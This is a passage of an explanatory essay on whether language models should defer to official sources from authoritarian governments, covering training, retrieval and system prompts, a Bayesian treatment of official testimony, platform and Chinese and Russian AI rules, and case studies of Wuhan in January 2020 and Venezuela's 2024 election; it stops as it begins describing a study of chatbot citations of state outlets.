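# How language models should treat official sources from authoritarian governments

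## What it means to defer to an official source

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to take to a search engine or a newspaper, such as where to vote, whether a curfew applies tonight, or how many people died at a demonstration. Developers want the answers to rest on trustworthy sources, and for many questions the obvious choice is a public body, such as the tax office for tax rates or the electoral commission for polling hours.

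An authoritarian government is one that voters, courts and a free press cannot effectively check or remove, though people disagree about where the line falls. Such governments have tax offices and electoral commissions, and their officials may be entirely dependable on tax rates. But the same state's interior ministry announces the death toll after police clear a square, and no newspaper is allowed to print a different figure. An instruction to "rely on official sources" covers both announcements, though whoever wrote it probably had sources like the tax office in mind.

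### The terms

An *official source* is a body that speaks for a state, such as a ministry, court, police force or statistics office. An *authoritative source* is one that a rule or a developer treats as reliable enough to settle a question, whether or not it is official. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT takes live vote counts from the Associated Press, a news agency that is authoritative here but not official, while election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results".

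*State-controlled media* are outlets whose editorial line is set by a government, whoever owns them. China's Xinhua News Agency is a clear example. State Media Monitor's *Xinhua* (2026) reports that the agency's 2026 budget includes an instruction for staff to remember that they are Party people before they are Xinhua people. A *public broadcaster* is also publicly funded or state-owned, but its government does not direct its journalism. Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* gives the British and Canadian broadcasting corporations as examples.

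Funding alone is a poor test of state control. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sorts outlets into seven models by their funding, governance and editorial control. It labels an outlet "State-Controlled" only if the outlet depends on the state in all three respects and gets at least half its annual budget from direct state support. In 2026 the Monitor removed Xinhua from that class because the agency's accounts put the government appropriation at 29.3 per cent of its resources and do not identify the customers behind the largest share. Editorial control had not loosened, and the Monitor still ranks Xinhua among the most directly Party-controlled organisations it tracks. A filter based on the "State-Controlled" list would have stopped covering Xinhua that year. Private ownership can mislead in the same way. The typology, in a text updated in 2025, cites reports that Hungary's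 government controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation, with no state ownership on paper.

*Deference* means stating a source's claim as fact because of who made it, without weighing the evidence for it. *Attribution* means reporting a claim and who made it, without asserting that it is true. If a model's only ground is a statement from the interior ministry, writing "Armed men attacked the police station" is deference, while writing "The interior ministry says that armed men attacked the police station" is attribution. A model that had weighed video and hospital records might also write the first sentence, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the model deferred. One way to test for deference is to change the other evidence but keep the ministry's statement the same, because a deferring model will still give the same answer.

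### Where deference can enter a model

A model can end up trusting a government without anyone instructing it to. Official accounts can gain influence over its answers at five or more points, and different people control those points.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, mostly from the web. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says that models "learn from a broad range of data"; developers do not program their behaviour line by line. If most of what has been published about an event repeats the *state narrative*, the account a government promotes, including its words for the people and acts involved, the model may learn that account as the ordinary way to describe the event. States can publish on a large scale. Xinhua's wire, for example, runs in 15 languages and supplies more than 8,200 news organisations. Deference learned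 this way is hard to find and switch off because nobody deliberately wrote it into the model.

Developers write rules for *post-training*, the later training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's document on how its models should behave, requires them to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources. Where a topic has several perspectives, the model should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Evidential support is a good standard anywhere. Acceptance is a worse one, because when the state controls the press, the view that every outlet prints is the one the state permits. OpenAI's own example from China does contradict the state narrative, however. When a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the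 protests and massacre of 1989 and mention the censorship that followed. OpenAI marks an answer that dwells on the square's monuments and celebrations as a violation.

Anthropic's corresponding document, its January 2026 constitution for Claude, deals with governments more directly. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Read literally, that rules out deference. But such documents describe a company's aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), who introduce tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, call the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. Experiments are needed to show whether models in fact lean towards officials.

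Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, in which a search component finds documents at the time of the question and gives them to the model to answer from. If the ranking favours government domains, the ministry's page comes first, and a model that reads only the top few results may miss the lawyers' association or the exile newspaper that disputes it. The model can then repeat the ministry's version even if it weighs those results fairly. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites, and it says the company might issue more specific guidance on how to weight search results. These concerns apply only when the model searches. For the 2026 US midterms, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes more than 600 test prompts, built from over 200 questions in three variations each, used to check whether election questions trigger a web search.

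The *system prompt* is a block of instructions that a company building on a model places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. A travel app's system prompt might include the instruction "For security conditions, rely on the host country's interior ministry." Anthropic lets such companies restrict topics or set a persona, but forbids them to have Claude give false information that could deceive the user. An instruction to trust a ministry doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the company may not know whether the ministry's next bulletin will be true. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know the default has changed. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where customisation by outside parties must not introduce biases or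 omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

A product can defer to an official source even when its model does not, by linking users to an official site regardless of what the model's answer contains. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI (2024) worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents the officials who run elections in most states, to direct voters to the association's site, CanIVote.org. About a million ChatGPT responses did so in the final month. For that year's European Parliament election, ChatGPT directed users to the Parliament's voting site. Google's Richardson, in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, describes links to official resources across the company's search and AI products. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* describes a Claude banner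 that links to TurboVote, a voter information service from the nonprofit Democracy Works.

Some election advocates want chatbots to defer more to official sources. States United's *AI and Elections* treats state election websites as authoritative and tests how reliably chatbots send voters there. Across nearly 1,000 responses about six US states, ChatGPT mentioned the state's site in 39.4 per cent and Google's AI in 55.6 per cent, which States United counted as a failing. That criticism is reasonable for Arizona or Michigan, but the same scoring would also reward a model for sending voters to the electoral commission in a country where the commission answers to the incumbent.

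### Four things an official statement may show

In a hypothetical case, the interior ministry of an authoritarian state publishes an *emergency decree* on a Tuesday. An emergency decree is an executive order that cites a threat to suspend ordinary rights or procedures. This one bans gatherings of more than ten people in the capital for thirty days, "in response to the armed riots of Sunday night". When users ask a chatbot about the decree, how much the ministry's text can help depends on what they want to know.

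A ministry is the best source for what it announced, barring a hacked website or a forged document. State-controlled media can also be the best source for what the state said. Under Chinese rules that date from 1950, central government announcements go out through Xinhua, and State Media Monitor notes that Xinhua's text controls where wordings differ. A model that refused to read Xinhua would therefore miss the definitive version.

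A ministry's announcement of a ban is fair evidence that the ban is legally in force, because the ministry knows what it has signed and the police will act on it. But the ban may lack legal force if it hasn't been published in the official gazette, if parliament doesn't confirm it within a set number of days, if a court suspends it, or if the constitution reserves such powers to another body. Where no court dares to strike down a decree, announcement and legal force are nearly the same thing. Someone deciding whether to attend a vigil on Saturday needs to hear about the ban at once, even if it may be invalid, because the police may still arrest her under it.

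Deferring to an official source can mean accepting its factual claims as true. Suppose a ministry bans gatherings by decree and gives "armed riots" as its only reason. Its statement is weak evidence that the riots happened. The ministry has the police reports, so it may well know what happened, but it has every reason to describe the events as riots because the decree depends on that description. The phrase also combines several claims: that there was violence, that the crowd started it, and that people in the crowd carried weapons. A model can accept all of them without noticing. If it writes "After armed riots on Sunday, the government banned gatherings," it asserts the ministry's version as fact, even though the sentence seems to be only about the ban. "The government banned gatherings, citing what it called armed riots" avoids this by attributing the description to the government.

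The ministry's word is no evidence that the measure is justified. Even if every factual claim in the decree is true, whether a few armed people on one night warrant a month-long ban on assemblies across a whole city is still a question of proportion, and a ministry that issues an emergency decree will always call it necessary. The ministry may have good reasons, and a model can set them out, but their official source doesn't make them any stronger.

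An election commission's certificate is good evidence of who will take office, but much poorer evidence of who received more votes if the winner appointed the commissioners.

### What an official's word is worth, in numbers

Most of the dispute over official sources concerns the truth of factual claims, and there the value of a statement has a simple arithmetic. Philosophers call learning from another's say-so *testimony*, and they disagree, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, over whether it justifies belief in its own right or only by way of perception, memory and inference. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, can be put to work without settling that. In the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds. For an official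 who asserts a claim H, this becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(official says H | H true) / P(official says H | H false)

Odds are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, and people forget its denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so one has to ask what the official would have said if the claim had been false.

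Let H be the claim that some of Sunday's crowd carried firearms. Suppose the other evidence, such as a few blurred videos, puts the prior odds of H at 1 to 3. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose first that a ministry risks exposure if it lies. Rival newspapers have reporters in the hospitals, opposition members can demand the police logs, and a minister who falsely claimed there were guns would probably lose his job. The ministry would announce guns 90 times in 100 if there were any, and 5 times in 100 if there were none.

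(1/3) × (0.90 / 0.05) = (1/3) × 18 = 6

The odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. Based only on the ministry's word, a reader who thought the guns unlikely should now think them likely.

Suppose the officials know just as much as before, but there are no reporters, opposition or courts. The ministry wants its decree, so it will announce guns 90 times in 100, regardless of what happened.

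(1/3) × (0.90 / 0.90) = (1/3) × 1 = 1/3

The odds stay at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent, because the statement carries no information about the guns. The ministry may know exactly what happened, but its knowledge does not affect what it says.

A statement with a likelihood ratio of 1 is also no evidence that the crowd was unarmed. Fuggetta calls this kind of evidence neutral in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios*. The statement would count against the claim only if the ministry were more likely to make it when the claim is false than when it is true. A model is therefore also wrong to treat everything such a ministry says as evidence of the opposite.

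The two ministries differ in how likely someone is to contradict them, and a controlled press lowers that chance. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that local media in China commonly follow the lead of Xinhua, People's Daily and the broadcaster CCTV on major topics that affect people's livelihoods, and run a risk if they publish before Xinhua does. If a provincial paper must print the agency's line, it is as likely to print it when the line is false as when it is true, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A model that finds the agency's report and ten such reprints therefore has no more evidence than the agency's report alone provides.

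The ratio also depends on the claim, and can differ widely between claims from the same ministry. Suppose the second ministry, the one with nothing to fear, announces that its own officers shot three unarmed people. It might announce this 5 times in 100 if it were true, but only once in 1,000 if it were false. The ratio is 50, so prior odds of 1 to 3 become about 17 to 1. This admission is strong evidence, even though the same ministry's claim about the crowd's guns was worthless. Most real ministries fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how often their figures turn out to be wrong and on which subjects.

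People who write the rules take one of three positions. Some would have a model defer to the officials of the country concerned and state as fact what its ministries, courts and electoral commission announce. Others would have it give little or no weight to claims from any body or outlet that an authoritarian government controls. A third group would have it weigh each claim on its evidence, so that it might accept a ministry's account of the terms of a ban but give no weight to the same ministry's claims about guns.

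## The case for deferring to the officials of the country concerned

The main argument for deference is that a country's officials have the authority to decide and a foreign company does not. An electoral commission gets its powers from a constitution or statute, and a health ministry gets its powers from the government it belongs to. A company in San Francisco has no such powers over Kenya or Vietnam. If its chatbot tells millions of people there that the commission announced the wrong winner, they can't appeal against the answer or vote the company out. On this view, a foreign company should not correct the commission even where the government has captured it.

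The argument that officials have a mandate and an AI company doesn't is strong when applied to decisions but weaker when applied to facts. If a newspaper says an election count is false, the candidate the electoral commission declared the winner still takes office. Defenders of deference can reply that a newspaper is one of many sources, whereas a single model may give much of a country nearly the same answer. In an authoritarian state, the ministry's mandate is also doubtful because voters can't remove the government that appoints the minister, though this doesn't give the company a mandate either.

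With a uniform rule, the company also doesn't have to grade governments. "Report what the electoral commission certifies" works the same way in Norway and in Belarus, and a user in either country can predict the answer. If the rule applied only to trustworthy commissions, someone would have to decide which ones those are, and that person has political views, an employer and perhaps a home government on bad terms with the country. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to keep its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. A company with that goal could be tempted to trust officials in countries where it wants to do business and doubt the others, and a fixed rule would leave it less room to do so. The same goal could also lead a company to adopt deference in the first place, because governments rarely threaten companies for repeating official statements.

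Only the state has the full death register, the voter roll and the returns from every public hospital. A model that refuses to use official figures for infant mortality may have no figure to give, and it would often be rejecting a good one, because officials have no reason to lie about many of the things they count. But a state can be the only source because it has shut down the others, which also makes its figures less trustworthy.

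People also need to know what the authorities require of them, since police may enforce even an invalid ban. This is the most persuasive of the four arguments, but it supports only partial deference, because a model can report a curfew without endorsing the ministry's reasons for it.

Defenders also argue that a model can weigh evidence badly, and may do so confidently and in thousands of conversations at once. When a user asks about a polling place or a drug dose, referring them to the responsible office will often work better than relying on the model's judgement, even if the office sometimes makes mistakes.

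### Rules that companies have chosen

YouTube has tried this rule on a large scale for health videos. Its policies govern which videos it removes rather than what a language model should say, but they show what happens when a company writes "defer to the local authority" into a rule and has to keep it up to date.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube's then chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything against the recommendations of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, "would be a violation of our policy", as quoted by Gigafact. In August 2023 YouTube announced a broader framework with three categories, which were prevention, treatment and denial. According to UNMC Global Center for Health Security (2023), it covered content that "contradicts local health authorities or the World Health Organization". According to Medical Dialogues' *YouTube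 to prohibit cancer treatment misinformation*, YouTube would decide which topics to include by asking whether a condition carries a high public health risk, whether health authorities around the world have published guidance on it, and whether it tends to attract misinformation.

An earlier version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned claims that a country had no COVID-19 cases or deaths if either its own health authorities or the WHO had confirmed some. This mattered in countries whose governments hid outbreaks, because a video repeating a ministry's denial could break the rule if the WHO had confirmed the outbreak.

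By June 2025 YouTube had removed the WHO from its general rule, which now refers only to "local health authority (LHA) guidance". It had also retired its remaining standalone COVID-19 rules, citing the reduced burden of disease, and dropped the denial category. As of mid-2026, YouTube still bans content that "promotes transmission information that contradicts local health authorities". Under this rule, YouTube defers to national officials more completely than it did in 2023, and users in a country whose ministry is hiding an epidemic can no longer rely on WHO guidance to contradict it.

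YouTube's policy is milder than it sounds. It applies only where there is a serious risk of egregious harm, and YouTube may make exceptions for public-interest content such as parliamentary proceedings and "debates over ongoing government actions", for discussion of a particular medical study, and for people's accounts of their own experience. A doctor who describes what she saw on her ward might therefore keep her video up. But YouTube decides whether she qualifies for an exception, so the policy still depends on the company's judgement.

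Deferring to officials is also less predictable than it seems, because the rule changes whenever the authority changes its mind. YouTube warns that its policies may change with health authorities' guidance, and that there may be a delay. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote a web page to call the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" unsupported by evidence. Months later, YouTube's list of banned claims still included the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The two positions are compatible, since the agency stopped short of saying that the vaccine does cause autism. Still, a company that followed its local authority closely would at least have had to reconsider banning that claim. YouTube's fixed list protected users here because it didn't depend on the latest official statement.

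YouTube has never deferred to every government on elections. Its current *Elections misinformation policies* page covers only "free and fair democratic elections", so the company must decide which elections qualify before it applies the rule. A uniform rule was supposed to avoid grading governments in this way. For elections that qualify, the policy bans false claims about how and when to vote and about whether a candidate meets national legal requirements such as age and citizenship.

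Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Reverses Election Misinformation Policy* describes how YouTube began removing false claims of fraud in the US presidential election in December 2020, after several states had certified their results, and stopped in 2023. In 2024, YouTube still banned claims that the certified results of Germany's 2021 federal election and Brazil's 2014, 2018 and 2022 presidential elections were false. By March 2026 it had removed that clause. YouTube now has a rule protecting official instructions on how to vote, but none protecting official announcements of who won. Whatever YouTube's reasons, that is a sensible limit on deference, because an electoral office sets the polling hours but only reports the votes.

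Chatbot makers have added more official election information. In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict election-related answers in its chatbot, Gemini, and in 2024 it applied similar restrictions to other AI products. Richardson writes that by September 2026, Gemini and Google's AI search features were showing US users polling locations and deadlines from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, with results from the Associated Press. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for the US midterms. Democracy Works compiles the voting information with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes, and OpenAI adds links to official sources so that users can check it. Democracy Works describes itself as an "independent tech nonprofit", so in this arrangement too, the officials' information reaches the model through a private organization.

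These features are much narrower than the general position. OpenAI's live vote counts cover the United States and Brazil. Elsewhere, the company promises to keep improving how web search finds helpful information, with links. Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* says more broadly that Search and Gemini prioritise "authoritative election information" with direct links to official resources. It doesn't explain what they do when the official resource belongs to a commission that the incumbent controls. Anthropic tells users to verify anything important through "other official sources". That is good advice in most democracies, but a voter in Minsk who followed it to check an election result would get the government's number.

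### Rules that governments impose

In some countries, companies can't choose whether to defer to officials. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

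Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's list of national, social and personal virtues. It bans false and harmful information, as well as content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under other articles, providers bear the legal responsibility of a producer of online content. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

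A legal duty to avoid certain statements can produce much the same answers as a duty to defer, even though the measures do not order a model to repeat what a ministry announces. A provider who is liable for "false" information, in a country where officials decide what is false, has a strong reason to train its model to stay close to the official account. The provider has this incentive even though the final text asks only for effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable, whereas the draft of April 2023 would have required it to be true and accurate.

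Technical rules specify what providers should test. In February 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates the title. The document lists more than 30 safety risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are familiar in other countries. But CSET notes that the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

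The document calls for two banks of at least 500 test questions each. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of those in the second, which has to include questions about China's political system, image and history. The second bank reveals more for this debate because it penalises a model that avoids forbidden statements by declining to discuss politics at all. Providers therefore have an incentive to make their models answer such questions, and the answers have to be acceptable. Later experiments test how Chinese models respond in practice.

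China's regulators have since built on that document with a national standard, which they issued on 25 April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November that year, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is aimed mainly at services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", and it supports their filing, testing and evaluation. CSET questions how enforceable its stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. That doubt concerns the standard as a whole, and regulators may care much more about a model's answers on Tiananmen than about its paperwork on copyright.

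More rules followed in 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the method "small-incision" legislation, in which regulators write a targeted rule for each technology or risk on top of existing cybersecurity and data laws. One such rule covers AI systems that imitate human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Picozza's *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026) reports that the December 2025 draft required all generated content to conform to core socialist values and banned spreading rumours. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (People's Daily Online, 2026) presents the final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, mainly as a way to protect children and prevent emotional manipulation. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a rule can protect teenagers from a manipulative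 companion app and also limit what the app may tell them about politics.

Russia adopted an AI law in July 2026. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law covers large models with at least one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) lists human rights, respect for free will, and "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" among the law's principles.

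The Russian law relies more on incentives than the Chinese measures do. It creates two classes of domestic model, "sovereign" and "national". A sovereign model must be built entirely by a Russian developer, while a national one may include foreign components under an open licence. According to Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, developers in both classes can get state support, and their models are assessed for compliance with Russian law and those traditional values. Denuo, another law firm, cites the Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of the open models that businesses now build on. A Russian "national" model could therefore start from a model trained under Chinese rules and then undergo the Russian assessment. The government may also restrict certain sensitive settings, such as state information systems, to sovereign or national models,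 according to Interfax (2026).

Any country might require a language model to comply with its laws, but the effect on the model's factual answers depends on what those laws say. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian communications regulator told media outlets to use only official Russian sources when reporting on the operation. The following month, parliament made it a crime to spread "false information" about the armed forces, with prison terms of up to fifteen years. The regulator's instruction was addressed to news media and predates today's chatbots, but it is a clear case of compelled deference. A model bound by the same rules could hardly say that Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, which the defence ministry denies.

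### The argument from sovereignty

Governments that impose such rules defend them as an exercise of sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs without outside interference. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI suppliers should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs and social order.

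A senior Chinese regulator named Chen made the case again in September 2026, in a text reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (*China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales*, 2026). He called for stronger supervision of data, algorithms and applications, and listed false content and the manipulation of public opinion as risks. He accused certain nations of using their lead in AI to keep advanced technology from others under the pretext of national security. He said AI products in China had passed 500 million users by June 2026. In Russia, the official explanatory note to the AI law refers to "state and technological independence", according to Interfax, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has said that models must fully comply with Russian law and traditional values.

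The case for deferring to a country's officials has some merit. Few countries can build the most capable models, so people elsewhere will get answers about their own history from systems that foreign companies trained largely on foreign text. A supporter of democracy in Indonesia or Brazil may reasonably want a say in how such a system describes her country, and may not trust an American company to give a balanced account.

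Sovereignty, however, is a claim that one state makes against others. It can explain why a foreign company should obey local law or leave the market, but it gives no reason to think that the interior ministry's death toll is correct. Deferring to that figure also keeps conflicting counts from the country's own citizens, the people the sovereignty argument is meant to protect from manipulation. When the government is shaping public opinion, a rule that shields its account from foreign contradiction also prevents its errors from being corrected.

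### What OpenAI will let a country change

OpenAI has tried to give governments some of what they want. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out how far it will adapt its systems to particular countries. The company writes that governments tell it they want "sovereign AI they can build with us", beyond a translated product. At the time, it was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used local curricula and teaching methods, and exploring pilots with other countries under a programme called OpenAI for Countries.

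OpenAI's stated policy is not to defer to officials on facts. A local version of ChatGPT can sound different, but OpenAI says that localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", which follows from the objectivity rule in its Model Spec. A version for an authoritarian country could therefore use local idiom and respectful forms of address, but it couldn't call a massacre a riot just because the government does.

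When a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company promises to tell the user in each affected response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. It promises to identify anything added in the same way. Suppose a decree forbids publishing any death toll for a protest except the ministry's. On a plain reading of the promise, ChatGPT could comply by leaving out the hospital's count, but would have to say that it had removed casualty information because of a legal requirement. A reader who sees that notice knows that another account exists and that the state objects to it, so she has reason to look elsewhere. A government that wants people to believe its account is the only one may well object to the notice as much as to the hospital's count.

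The two promises are hard to reconcile. If the ministry says 12 people died and a hospital register shows 80, removing the second figure changes the balance of facts, even if a notice accompanies the removal. OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", which would surely include the whereabouts of police shooting at a crowd. The statement doesn't settle which promise takes priority when a law forbids that information. Finding out would require a real case, and perhaps a company willing to leave a market.

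The promises about facts and notices also apply only where OpenAI itself serves the consumer, as in ChatGPT. If a ministry builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model, the company's "red-line principles" still forbid using the model for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, or eroding participation in civic processes. But an assistant might give only the official version of a protest without violating these principles. Since governments are asking for systems they can help to build, the pressure to defer is likely to be greatest in assistants that ministries build.

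### Human-to-human transmission, January 2020

Two real events test the position where officials had the authority and most of the data, and their statements proved wrong or unsupported.

On 31 December 2019 the Wuhan health commission reported 27 cases of an unexplained pneumonia and said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. On 14 January 2020 the WHO wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of the new coronavirus. Six days later Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist who headed the government's expert team, confirmed on state television that the virus did spread between people. At the end of that month Chinese scientists published a study of the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and reported evidence of transmission among close contacts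 since the middle of December.

The WHO's message named the Chinese authorities as its source, but it still misled people. "No clear evidence" can mean that investigators looked hard and found nothing, that they hadn't looked much, or that they had found something and weren't ready to publish it. The Associated Press later reported, from internal documents, that on the same day, 14 January, the head of China's National Health Commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference that clustered cases suggested human-to-human transmission was possible. If officials would have made the same public statement whether or not the virus was spreading, the statement gave readers little evidence either way. But the WHO's name made it look like the finding of a second, independent authority. A model instructed to trust "the local health authority or the WHO" might have treated their agreement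 as confirmation, although both statements relied on the same investigation.

Defenders of deference can fairly reply that the WHO depends on its member states for information and had no power to send investigators into Wuhan uninvited. On 14 January hardly anyone outside China had data that could have settled whether the virus spread between people. A chatbot that announced human-to-human transmission that day would have been right, but on thin evidence, and the same readiness to override health authorities would make it wrong in many other cases, such as vaccine scares. Chinese officials also corrected the claim within a week, and a deferring model with access to the news would then have given the right answer.

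This reply is a better argument for caution than for deference. On that same 14 January, Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that limited human-to-human transmission was certainly possible, judging from experience with other respiratory viruses. A model could therefore have given a better answer using what was already public, without accusing anyone of lying. It could have said that nobody had shown sustained spread, but that similar viruses do spread between people and it would be wise to act as if this one might.

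A rule against contradicting officials would have done worse than a slow model. In Wuhan, the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang warned former classmates on 30 December about a cluster of SARS-like cases, and police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading false statements. YouTube had no COVID-19 policy at the time. Under the present wording of its policy, a video from those weeks in which a Wuhan doctor said that the disease passed from patient to patient would have been "transmission information that contradicts local health authorities", and would have stayed up only if YouTube granted an exception.

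### Venezuela's presidential election, July 2024

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024. Shortly after midnight, the National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2 per cent to 44.2 per cent for Edmundo González, the main opposition candidate, with about 80 per cent of the votes counted. On 2 August the council gave a fuller count of 51.95 to 43.18 per cent. It never published the results by voting machine, although it had done so in earlier elections, and blamed a cyberattack for its difficulties.

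Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The opposition organised its witnesses to collect these sheets and posted scans from more than 80 per cent of the machines online. They showed González with about 67 per cent of the vote and Maduro about 30. The Associated Press processed almost 24,000 of the images, covering 79 per cent of the machines, and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro.

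The missing sheets could not have rescued the official result. The council credited Maduro with 6,408,844 votes, or 51.95 per cent, which implies a total of

6,408,844 / 0.5195 ≈ 12.3 million votes.

If González already had 6.89 million, everyone else together could have had at most

12.3 − 6.89 ≈ 5.4 million.

So on the council's own total, González would have won even if every vote on the missing sheets had gone to Maduro. This holds only if the published sheets are genuine, and the government called them forgeries. A panel of United Nations experts, who had been in the country for the vote, reviewed a sample of the sheets and found that they had the security features of the original documents. It also reported that announcing an outcome without publishing detailed results had no precedent in contemporary democratic elections. The Carter Center, an American organisation that the electoral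 council had invited to observe, said that it could not verify the declared result and that the election could not be considered democratic.

A model that deferred to Venezuela's electoral council would have told users that Maduro won by 51.95% to 43.18%. Defenders of deference can say that a user who asked who would govern Venezuela needed the council's answer, since the Supreme Tribunal upheld the result on 22 August 2024 and Maduro took the oath of office in January 2025. They can add that foreign governments split over whom to recognise, so an American company whose model picked a side would have joined a diplomatic dispute. The argument is right about who held office but doesn't establish who got more votes, and a model can answer both questions in two sentences.

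The defenders' second reply is harder to dismiss. After the 2020 US election, many people also insisted that the certified result was false and circulated documents they believed proved it. A rule that allows a model to question a certified result in Venezuela also allows it to question one in Georgia or Arizona, where a confused or manipulated model could do real damage. The defenders would accept a wrong answer about Venezuela to get a firm one about the United States. The evidence seems to distinguish the two cases easily, since American officials published detailed results and courts and recounts tested the fraud claims, while the Venezuelan council withheld the breakdown needed to check its result. But a model can draw that distinction only by examining the evidence, which a model that defers to officials doesn't do.

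Some defenders might try to keep the rule by choosing a different official source, the tally sheets printed by the electoral council's own machines. A model that relied on them would, in a sense, still be deferring to the council, or at least to its records over its press conference. This gets the right answer, but it requires the model to notice that two official sources conflict and to weigh the evidence for which is more reliable.

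The same conflict could arise under OpenAI's arrangement for the United States and Brazil, where the live count and the certified result come from different bodies, but the company can expect them to agree in those two countries. In Venezuela, the agency's count of the tally sheets put González more than three and a half million votes ahead, but Maduro was the certified winner.

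## The case for discounting state-controlled sources

Venezuela's opposition could challenge the declared result because its witnesses had copies of the tally sheets. If the government had kept out every witness and closed every newspaper, the electoral council's figure would have been the only one available. People who want language models to discount state-controlled sources have that situation in mind. Where a government controls the press, nobody in the country can safely expose its false statements, so a reader may learn no more from what it says than from the unchecked ministry's announcement of guns.

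Supporters of discounting would mark down the outlet itself rather than just check officials' claims more carefully. Checking a claim takes independent evidence, which a government that controls the press has often suppressed. A state news agency can also mislead without printing a false sentence, so a model that checked each sentence would find nothing wrong. For example, the agency might report every injured police officer and no injured protesters.

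The amount of text is another obstacle. Bergmanis, a researcher at Tilde, a Latvian company that builds language models, writes in *The LLM data dilemma* that it is impossible to cross-check the trillions of words in large datasets. His team sorted its text partly by website instead. Some governments' supporters also seem to publish with models in mind. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that text from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, has reached Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for training. If developers discard such text, there is less to gain from producing it.

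A developer who accepts this case can remove state-controlled outlets from the training data, rank them lower when the model searches, or label them wherever the model cites them.

### How often chatbots cite state outlets

In *AI-Amplified Narratives*, Siskind (2026) measured how often three chatbots cite such outlets. She works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an advocacy think tank in Washington that calls itself nonpartisan and argues for tougher policies towards Iran, China and Russia. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, her team put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan.

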